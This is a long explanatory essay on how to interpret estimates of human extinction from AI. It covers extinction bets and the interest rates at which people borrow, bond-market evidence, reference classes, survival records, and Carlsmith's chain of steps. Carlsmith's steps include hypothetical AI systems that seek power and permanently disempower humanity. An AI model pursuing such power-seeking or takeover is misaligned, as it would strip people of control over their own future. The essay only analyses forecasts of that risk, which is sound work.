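Suppose a woman puts the probability of human extinction within ten years at 10%, and a bookmaker offers her two tickets, with all payments due at the end of the decade. The first pays £100 if humanity is extinct. She would pay nothing for it, because she could never spend the winnings. The second pays £100 if humanity survives. She would pay up to £100 for it, because she has to pay only if she is alive to collect. Her prices add up to £100, as they should, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her (a set of bets that guarantees her a loss). But someone certain of survival would quote the same prices, and so would someone who put extinction at 60%.

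Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of money depends on which state of the world comes about. Let p be the probability of an event, v₁ the value to someone of an extra pound if it happens, and v₀ the value if it doesn't. Her price for a £1 ticket on the event is

p × v₁ / (p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₀).

If v₁ and v₀ are equal, the price is p, as Ramsey and de Finetti wanted. If v₁ is zero, the price is zero for any p below 1.

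The problem also arises with ordinary insurance. One homeowner thinks there is a 2% chance of a flood and would value a pound 1.5 times as much after one. Her neighbour puts the chance at 1% but has no savings, so a pound would be worth three times as much to him after a flood. Both would pay about £3 for £100 of cover. An insurer can look up how often the river floods to work out whose estimate is nearer the truth, but nobody can check estimates of extinction that way.

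The same reasoning applies to stocks and bonds. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that payouts after extinction are presumably worth nothing to investors. If two assets pay out on the same date, the chance of surviving until then multiplies both prices equally, so it cancels out of their ratio, which depends only on what investors expect if they survive.

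### When the optimist pays first

A pessimist can spend winnings only before extinction, so the economist Bryan Caplan proposed paying the pessimist in advance. In January 2017, he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world using an AI under their own control.

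Nobody else accepted the offer until Greg Colburn did in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date. Caplan considers this a much better deal because he doubles his money in less than four years instead of nearly thirteen. He adds that a pessimist should also prefer the new bet, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

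Colburn's side breaks even when the $250 is worth as much to him as the repayment he expects to make. If about 3.7 years remain, that is

250 = (1 − p) × 500 / (1 + r)^3.7.

Here p is his probability that the world ends by the bet's deadline, and r is the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he would be willing to borrow if he were sure of surviving. r measures his impatience and his need for credit. The table gives the lowest p at which each bet is worth taking.

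| Real borrowing rate | 2017 bet (13 years) | 2026 bet (3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 29% |
| 15% | 0% | 16% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% |

A patient person with savings would accept Colburn's terms only if they thought extinction about as likely as not, while someone paying off a credit card may accept them even if they think it very unlikely. An observer who doesn't know r therefore can't infer p from the fact that someone took the bet. Caplan recognized this in 2017, when he called the first bet primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030.

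The bet has a further weakness, which the economist Scott Sumner raised in the comments when he asked how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Extinction would cancel a bank loan as well as a debt to Caplan, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 5% above inflation should do that before he borrows from Caplan at 21%, however sure he is of doom. If he takes Caplan's money anyway, either he has run out of cheaper credit or he wants something from the bet besides money.

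The risk of default also distorts the terms. If Colburn thinks there is a 20% chance that he himself won't repay even if the world survives, his break-even probability of extinction at a 5% rate falls from 40% to 25%. Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was linked to his belief in doom, and someone who expects the world to end before 2030 has little reason to save for a debt due then. Caplan's willingness to lend is no more informative. If he could earn a safe 2% above inflation elsewhere, he should accept the 2026 terms at any probability of extinction below about 46%, or below 33% if he allows for the same risk of default. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% could therefore take Caplan's side.

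The sums are also too small to keep anyone's bets in line with their beliefs. At a 5% rate, a man who needs a 40% chance of extinction to break even on Colburn's terms, but believes the chance is 30%, expects to lose about $42 in today's money. He might accept that loss for a mention on a well-known economist's blog. Yudkowsky had an odder motive. He explained in the comments that he had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked to bet on doom in the hope that Caplan would win again. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

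A commenter on the same post described a better-designed bet, in which the large payment is due only if people are alive to enjoy it. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligence that isn't aligned and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky's acceptance suggests that he gave that combination less than a 1% chance. But he could have done so because he thought survival was very unlikely or because he thought nobody would build the superintelligence in his lifetime.

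### Saving and borrowing as evidence of belief

Caplan has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This argument is about what people do with all their money, so it avoids the problem of small stakes.

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, comes closest to passing the test. Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", according to Business Today. He also said that he does not save for retirement and has not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for about a decade. The lack of 401(k) contributions is weak evidence, because the account dates from his time at Google, which he left in 2014, and former employees generally can't keep contributing to an old employer's plan. His statement that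 he doesn't save for retirement at all is better evidence, and it is consistent with the probability he gave. A 50% risk over ten years is 6.7% a year at a constant rate, more than most savers can expect to earn above inflation.

He should not necessarily borrow heavily as well. Suppose a worker has £300,000 to live on in this decade and the same in the next, can save or borrow at 5% above inflation, and values a 10% rise in spending equally at any level. If she is sure she will live through the second decade, she should save about £58,000 from the first. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that extinction will deprive her of the second, she should still save about £45,000. At 50% she should borrow, but only about £23,000, or nine months' income, because she has an even chance of living to repay it. She should borrow on anything like the scale of Caplan's spree only if she is nearly certain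 of extinction. At 95% she should borrow about £161,000, if a bank would lend it to her.

So someone like Hubinger can make ordinary pension contributions without contradicting a p(doom) of 10%. Caplan's test is a stronger objection to people who are nearly certain of extinction and expect it soon, but they may also have reasons to save. Someone who expects AI to take her job if it doesn't kill her has a reason to save more. Someone who hopes to prevent extinction may want to keep money for the years when it could make a difference. And someone who thinks she will probably lose everything can still sensibly plan for the case in which she doesn't, since her plans matter only then.

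Strange Loop Canon, a blog on technology and economics, records two common answers to why people who fear extinction from AI don't trade on that belief. Some say they did, by buying Nvidia shares, and got rich. Others say that nobody can trade on an event so unlike anything before it. The Nvidia purchases show that the buyers expected demand for AI chips to grow while people were still alive, since the shares would be worth nothing after extinction.

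People change their plans when they learn that they may die sooner or later than they thought. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) collects several examples. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had a diagnosis or could see their neighbours recovering, which is much stronger evidence than anyone has for a p(doom).

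### Interest rates as evidence

One person's saving depends on too many private circumstances to show much about her beliefs, so the same three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, looked at everybody's saving at once. They first made their argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Investors who expected extinction would see little point in saving, and those who expected AI to make them very rich would also save less, since they could afford to spend now. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money, so long-term real interest rates should rise.

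The argument rests on a standard equation known as the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + σg.

The real interest rate is r, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, the real rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and 31% when growth is 30%.

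A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ almost one for one. Hubinger's 10% over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. Lenders who expected that risk of nobody being around to enjoy the repayment would need about 1.06 percentage points more interest, raising a 3% rate to about 4.1%.

Nobody could confidently detect an effect of that size. During 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, nearly twice as much as a 10% risk would add. Chow and colleagues attribute the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Across dozens of countries, they found that changes in expected growth never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in real-rate changes.

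The method works better for predicting whether AI will transform the economy than for predicting whether it will kill people. Chow and colleagues put one set of forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI into their model and got a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% without such AI. When they raised the chance that the AI would be misaligned, and so fatal, from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. In the model from an earlier paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), "doom" and "bliss" (growth so fast that nobody lacks anything) have identical effects on asset prices, because an extra dollar is worthless after either.

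Fear of a catastrophe that most people survive could lower interest rates instead of raising them, because people who expect to live through it have a reason to save, and more saving lowers rates. If investors feared both a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and human extinction, the effects on interest rates could partly cancel.

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors assigned very little probability to transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who thinks investors are wrong can bet on interest rates rising. Christiano, the alignment researcher, wrote that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. But this trade pays only if other investors change their minds while the profits can still be spent. Someone who expects a sudden takeover has no reason to make this trade, so the absence of such trades is weak evidence against people with the most extreme views.

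In their 2026 paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner, although the theory predicts that yields should rise in those cases. Under the simplest model, the average release either cut investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance they assigned to doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. A change in that chance can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds also became more expensive relative to inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity, and the chance of extinction cancels out of that ratio.

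Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly moved when he pooled the two. He also calculated that if the effects in the earlier study reflected changes in belief about doom or bliss, the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered the yearly probability of either by a total of three percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 3% a year, or about 26% over a decade. It seems very unlikely that they did, which suggests that something other than fear of extinction was moving bond yields.

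Economists have proposed several explanations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi take from this line of work the explanation that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its bonds safer. Rates can also rise without any fear of death. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models people competing for wealth before transformative AI arrives because the rich will control more of it, which pushes rates up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing, so any simple link to interest rates is doubtful. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative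 AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in rates.

### A bet on growth that somebody can settle

Another approach is to bet on something that would probably happen before extinction and leave people alive to pay. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed to such a bet on X, and three others joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

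| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds, a bettor on fast growth gains $4 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. If q is his probability of fast growth, he breaks even when 4q = 1 − q, so q must be at least 20% for him to take the bet. Moll's side should put the probability at 20% or lower. The stakes are large enough to hurt, unlike Caplan's $250, but the bet still gives only an upper or lower limit on each person's probability, and Moll's could be 19% or 0.1%.

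Neither MacAskill nor Moll pays until their bet ends, and the terms adjust the stakes for inflation. This avoids the lost investment returns that ruin many long bets. Kurzweil and Kapor handed over their stakes at the start of their 27-year bet, and *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calculates the cost of doing so. If the stakes earn 3% a year and the stock market would have earned 7%, even a bettor who is certain to win an even-odds bet should refuse any that lasts more than about 18 years. Because neither has paid in advance, MacAskill and Moll have only each other's reputation as security.

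The value of money still depends on the outcome, though less than with extinction. If fast growth doubled a winner's income and halved the value of an extra dollar to him, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. MacAskill may be an exception, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, and he might think such a charity would need money more if growth were explosive.

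Extinction affects this bet too. Suppose MacAskill gave fast growth an 18% chance, everyone dying before growth arrived or the bet expired a 10% chance, and neither a 72% chance. He could ignore the 10%, since nobody would pay if everyone died. Among the outcomes in which somebody pays, the probability of fast growth would be 18/90, or 20%, and he would just break even. Someone who gave extinction no chance and fast growth 20% would accept the same odds.

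If MacAskill's side wins and AI was the cause, which the terms do not require, the result would refute those who think AI cannot transform an economy within a decade. It would not show that the AI was dangerous, and years of rapid growth under human control might reassure people. Caplan has a similar bet, running to 2044, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan says Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the changes will be good or bad.

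How much the result of the growth bet should change someone's p(doom) depends on how she thinks extinction would happen. One person might give extinction in the ten years after 2033 a 40% chance if the economy has taken off by then and 2.5% if it hasn't. If she gives take-off a 20% chance, her overall probability of extinction is 10%. Another person might expect a superintelligence to appear suddenly in a laboratory, before it affects GDP, and give extinction a 10% chance in both cases. If Moll wins, the first person should lower her probability to 2.5% and the second should stay at 10%. MacAskill could have staked his $10,000 while holding either view.

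## Where a number can come from when there is no precedent

A bet shows at most what the bettor believes, and the bettor still has to get the number from somewhere. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in three ways. She can count how often similar things have happened, calculate the number from a theory of how the world works, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI. In a new preface to the essay, reissued in October 2026, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

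### Why extinction by AI is a hard case

Most estimates of risk start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer who picks a different set of past drivers might get an answer that differs by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that in 2015 a Greek exit from the euro looked unique, yet a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

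The choice of reference class can also determine the answer before anyone looks at AI. None of the many thousands of new technologies so far has ended humanity, so using them as the reference class makes the risk look minute. But the Neanderthals died out after our species spread into their territory, and a reference class of such encounters makes the risk look enormous. Some writers make a similar comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

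A good theory can provide a basis for a probability when there are no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which a thief is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Once Holmes knows this, he can put the chance of catching the man at exactly two-thirds. Nobody has such a theory for AI. The nearest attempts, such as Kurzweil's in 2002, estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain, which has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

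The remaining source is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. They argue that judgment must also rest on past cases or a theory, even if the forecaster can't put them into words. An estate agent may be unable to say why she feels a buyer will pull out, but she has watched hundreds of sales, whereas someone forecasting extinction from AI has no past cases to draw on.

### The defence of numbers for unique events

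In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for events without precedent. He first argues that refusing to give a percentage only makes experts harder to understand. If experts tell a space agency that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, the agency will want to know whether they mean 5% or 25%, because it would plan differently for each.

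He also denies that a percentage indicates how much evidence the speaker has, since anyone who wants to know that can ask. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. But after nine heads in ten tosses, the chance is still 50% for the fair coin and much higher for the suspect one. A p(doom) resembles the suspect coin's 50%, because a single discovery could change it a lot.

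Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI less firmly than their probabilities about Mars. But if nobody knew anything about the future of AI, as some people claim, he argues that they should put the chance of doom at 50%. He thinks most people reject that figure because they know quite a lot, starting with the fact that most technologies don't destroy the world. That fact lowers their estimate, but AI is more likely to destroy the world than most technologies are, so they have to raise it again, and they can't work out by how much from a count of past technologies.

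Even for someone completely ignorant, 50% is doubtful, because the number depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes AI that kills everyone, AI that rules everyone and AI that does neither, and gives each the same probability, extinction gets only a third. Ignorance is also a poor reason for avoiding small numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about volcanoes. Asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is 700 times too high.

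Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and they call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. In the new preface they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises a project in which experts forecast the progress of AI. They still object that estimates of extinction risk from AI lack support and that governments should not rely on them. But they themselves think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

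A probability that nobody can derive may still be worth following. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had no formula, but they raised their estimate as evidence came in, to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, everyone knew that troops massing on a border might mean an invasion, and the forecasters had their answer within weeks. People who forecast extinction from AI have not agreed on what would count as a comparable warning sign.

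*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have only experts' rough assessments, and they still have to choose, because doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers had better evidence than anyone estimating p(doom), since they had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. But they too had to judge from a few worrying signs the risk of a disaster that had not yet happened.

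### Asteroids and other small disasters

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe that nobody has observed because they have records of thousands of small impacts. Impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and scientists can extend this pattern to impacts larger than any on record, since the same physics applies to rocks of all sizes. As a simplified example, if impacts of a certain energy happened once a century and every tenfold increase in energy made them ten times rarer, an impact 10,000 times as powerful would happen about once in a million years. Scientists also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

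Without such physics, extending a pattern is much riskier. titotal shows this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks were rarer, in a regular pattern. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives terrorists a 3 in a billion chance of causing extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends the trend over a further ten-million-fold range. The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over that further range the difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

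AI has killed far too few people for anyone to fit a trend, and titotal expects that trying anyway would give a very low probability of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

Asteroids also have a natural baseline. Scientists can work out how often large ones would hit the Earth if nobody intervened, and then ask separately whether people could deflect one. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. AI would not exist if people did nothing, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

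### What survival so far shows

Humanity's survival provides another kind of record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and any natural danger nobody has thought of yet.

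At a constant yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about a 10% chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The genus *Homo* is much older than our species, and its record suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000.

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.01% over a decade. Hubinger's 10% is nearly 900 times as high, so he must think AI is far more dangerous than all natural causes combined. The survival record can't disprove his estimate, because AI didn't exist for almost all of those 200,000 years. Humanity has survived for nearly four years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A yearly risk of 45% would have left about a 10% chance of surviving that long, so by the standard that gives 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, those four years rule out only yearly risks above about 45%.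 They are also evidence only about the systems people have used so far, not about superintelligence.

Survival is also hard to use as evidence because only survivors can examine it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of physical disaster has destroyed all but one in a thousand planets, and a 50% chance that planets are safe from it. Because the Earth still exists, she would ordinarily lower the chance of the first possibility to about 0.1%. But whichever is true, anyone able to ask the question is on a planet that survived. If that makes the Earth's survival worthless as evidence, she should stay at 50%.

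*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists considered whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Before the collider opened, they were reassured that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. They overlooked that observers would see much the same thing in a dangerous universe, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. On this basis they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

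Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to affect their limits, because the limits agree with the extinction rate of other mammals and with how long other human-like species lasted. Those species did not have to survive for us to be here.

### Multiplying the steps

When there are no past cases to count, a forecaster can split the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. The best-known attempt to do this for AI is Carlsmith's, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. He then estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

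| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
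| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

The last two columns lower and raise every step by ten percentage points, capped at 100%. Few people could confidently say that 40% is right for the third step and 50% is wrong, yet the final probability in the higher column is eight times that in the lower one. Shifting every step by 20 points gives results from 0.4% to 26%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave about 1% and 40%, and he admitted that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

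By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which of his estimates had changed. If he had raised the two 40% steps to 56% and left the rest alone, the total would have been 10.1%, and the increase would mean that he thought alignment and containment looked harder than before. If he had instead become certain of the first two steps, the total would have been 9.9%, and the increase would mean only that he thought AI was arriving sooner and that companies wanted it, with no added pessimism about control.

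Still, the chain is closer to a forecast than Hubinger's post, because a reader can see which news should change the number. A reader who now regards the first step as certain can replace the 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. She can also adapt the chain to estimate the chance of extinction. Carlsmith's chain ends in disempowerment, but *Extinction of the human species* stresses that extinction would require killing virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leaving any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. If half of all disempowerments ended that way, Carlsmith's original numbers would give about a 2.7% chance of extinction.

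Long chains tend to lower the result because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Someone who gives every step 90% gets 53% with six steps, 28% with twelve and 12% with twenty, even if the longer chains only divide the same story into smaller steps. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. He also pointed out that a short chain can hide necessary steps.

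A pessimist can use the same method in reverse by listing six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. At 60% each, the chance of survival is under 5%. The optimist and the pessimist can each judge every step fairly and still reach opposite extremes, because the result depends on which outcome they describe as needing many things to happen. Carlsmith acknowledged that catastrophe could also happen without one of his steps. He would add a percentage point or two for this, though he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

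### When one step makes the next more likely

Chains also go wrong when people treat related steps as independent. titotal gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

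Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a serious contender, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a passing craze, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%. But if he survives it, he is probably a serious contender, so his chance rises to 82% at the second stage, 89% at the third, and about 90% at each remaining stage. His chance of surviving all six is 27%, about 17 times the 1.6% we would get by multiplying six 50% chances together.

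Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for the connection between steps, since each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But it is hard to work out what the world would be like if they had. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the people in charge would probably have missed or ignored several warnings, which would make them more likely to fail at the next step too. The damage might also finally shock governments into acting, so a forecaster can't assume that allowing for the connection always raises the overall probability.

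### One survey and two averages

Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put Carlsmith's steps to 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. His version of the questions set no deadline and assumed that somebody had invented general AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe, but his headline figure from the same answers was 1.6%.

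Bates got it by drawing one person's answer to each question at random, multiplying the answers, and repeating this 5,000 times. Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, had used the method with two colleagues to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. About half of Bates's results were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. The ordinary, arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by n.

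The choice of mean accounts for nearly all of the difference. When the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means. Taking the arithmetic mean of his 5,000 results would therefore have given about 18.7% again, apart from chance and small adjustments to the data. The random draws show how widely the results vary, but they don't lower the overall probability.

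Which mean is right depends on what the results represent. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The arithmetic mean is about 20% and the geometric mean is 2%. In 1,000 such cases, about 500 would have a 40% risk and produce 200 catastrophes, while the other 500 would produce one at most. Someone who doesn't know which case she is in should therefore put her risk at 20%. If Bates's results are possible worlds, as he describes them, the arithmetic mean is the right one and 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe.

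The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's opinions about the same world. If 41 people say one in a million and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 1.2%, almost entirely because of one person's answer, while the geometric mean stays close to one in a million. But extreme optimists can have a similar effect on the geometric mean. If 41 people say 20% and one says one in a trillion, it falls to 11%, and a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero. (Bates counted answers of 0% as 1%.) Neither mean takes into account whether the outlier knows something that the others don't.

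Bates's method also ignores how each person's answers to the different steps are related. It can combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about containment, even if nobody in the survey holds both views. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%, somewhat higher than 18.7%. We would expect a higher answer if the same people were pessimistic about several steps, but a difference that small could have other causes.

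His main point doesn't depend on which mean is right. An average of 18.7% can hide a good chance that the risk is very small and a small chance that it is enormous, and he argues that finding out which is true would be very valuable. He also considers 1.6% a high risk, and says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if it had that chance of killing him.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

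Every calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues suggest allowing for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), and its readers have to estimate the rest.

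Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is mistaken and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

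Serious mistakes are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin also left something out when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he didn't know that radioactivity was heating it.

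Very small probabilities are therefore hard to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in the argument, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster given a mistake, the risk would still be 1 in 10 billion, which is 10^30 times his figure. That might be a risk worth taking, but the calculation that gave 10^−40 would contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

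The formula also lowers high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the probability that AI will kill everyone at 90%. If the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, and the risk would otherwise be 1%, the overall probability should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 45%. For Yampolskiy's 99.99% to hold, his argument about machines nobody has built would have to be more reliable than the average biomedical paper. Even if extinction were certain if his argument was right, and 50% likely if it was wrong, the chance of a mistake could be no more than 1 in 5,000.

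Huang's near-zero figure has the same problem. If there is a 5% chance that his reasons for confidence are mistaken, and a 5% risk of extinction if they are, the total risk is at least 0.25%. A middle estimate, such as Hubinger's 10%, could move either way. If his reasoning has a 50% chance of being wrong, the estimate falls to 5.5% when the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 15% when it is 20%.

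Some people object that this reasoning would forbid every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the estimate rises to about one in ten million.

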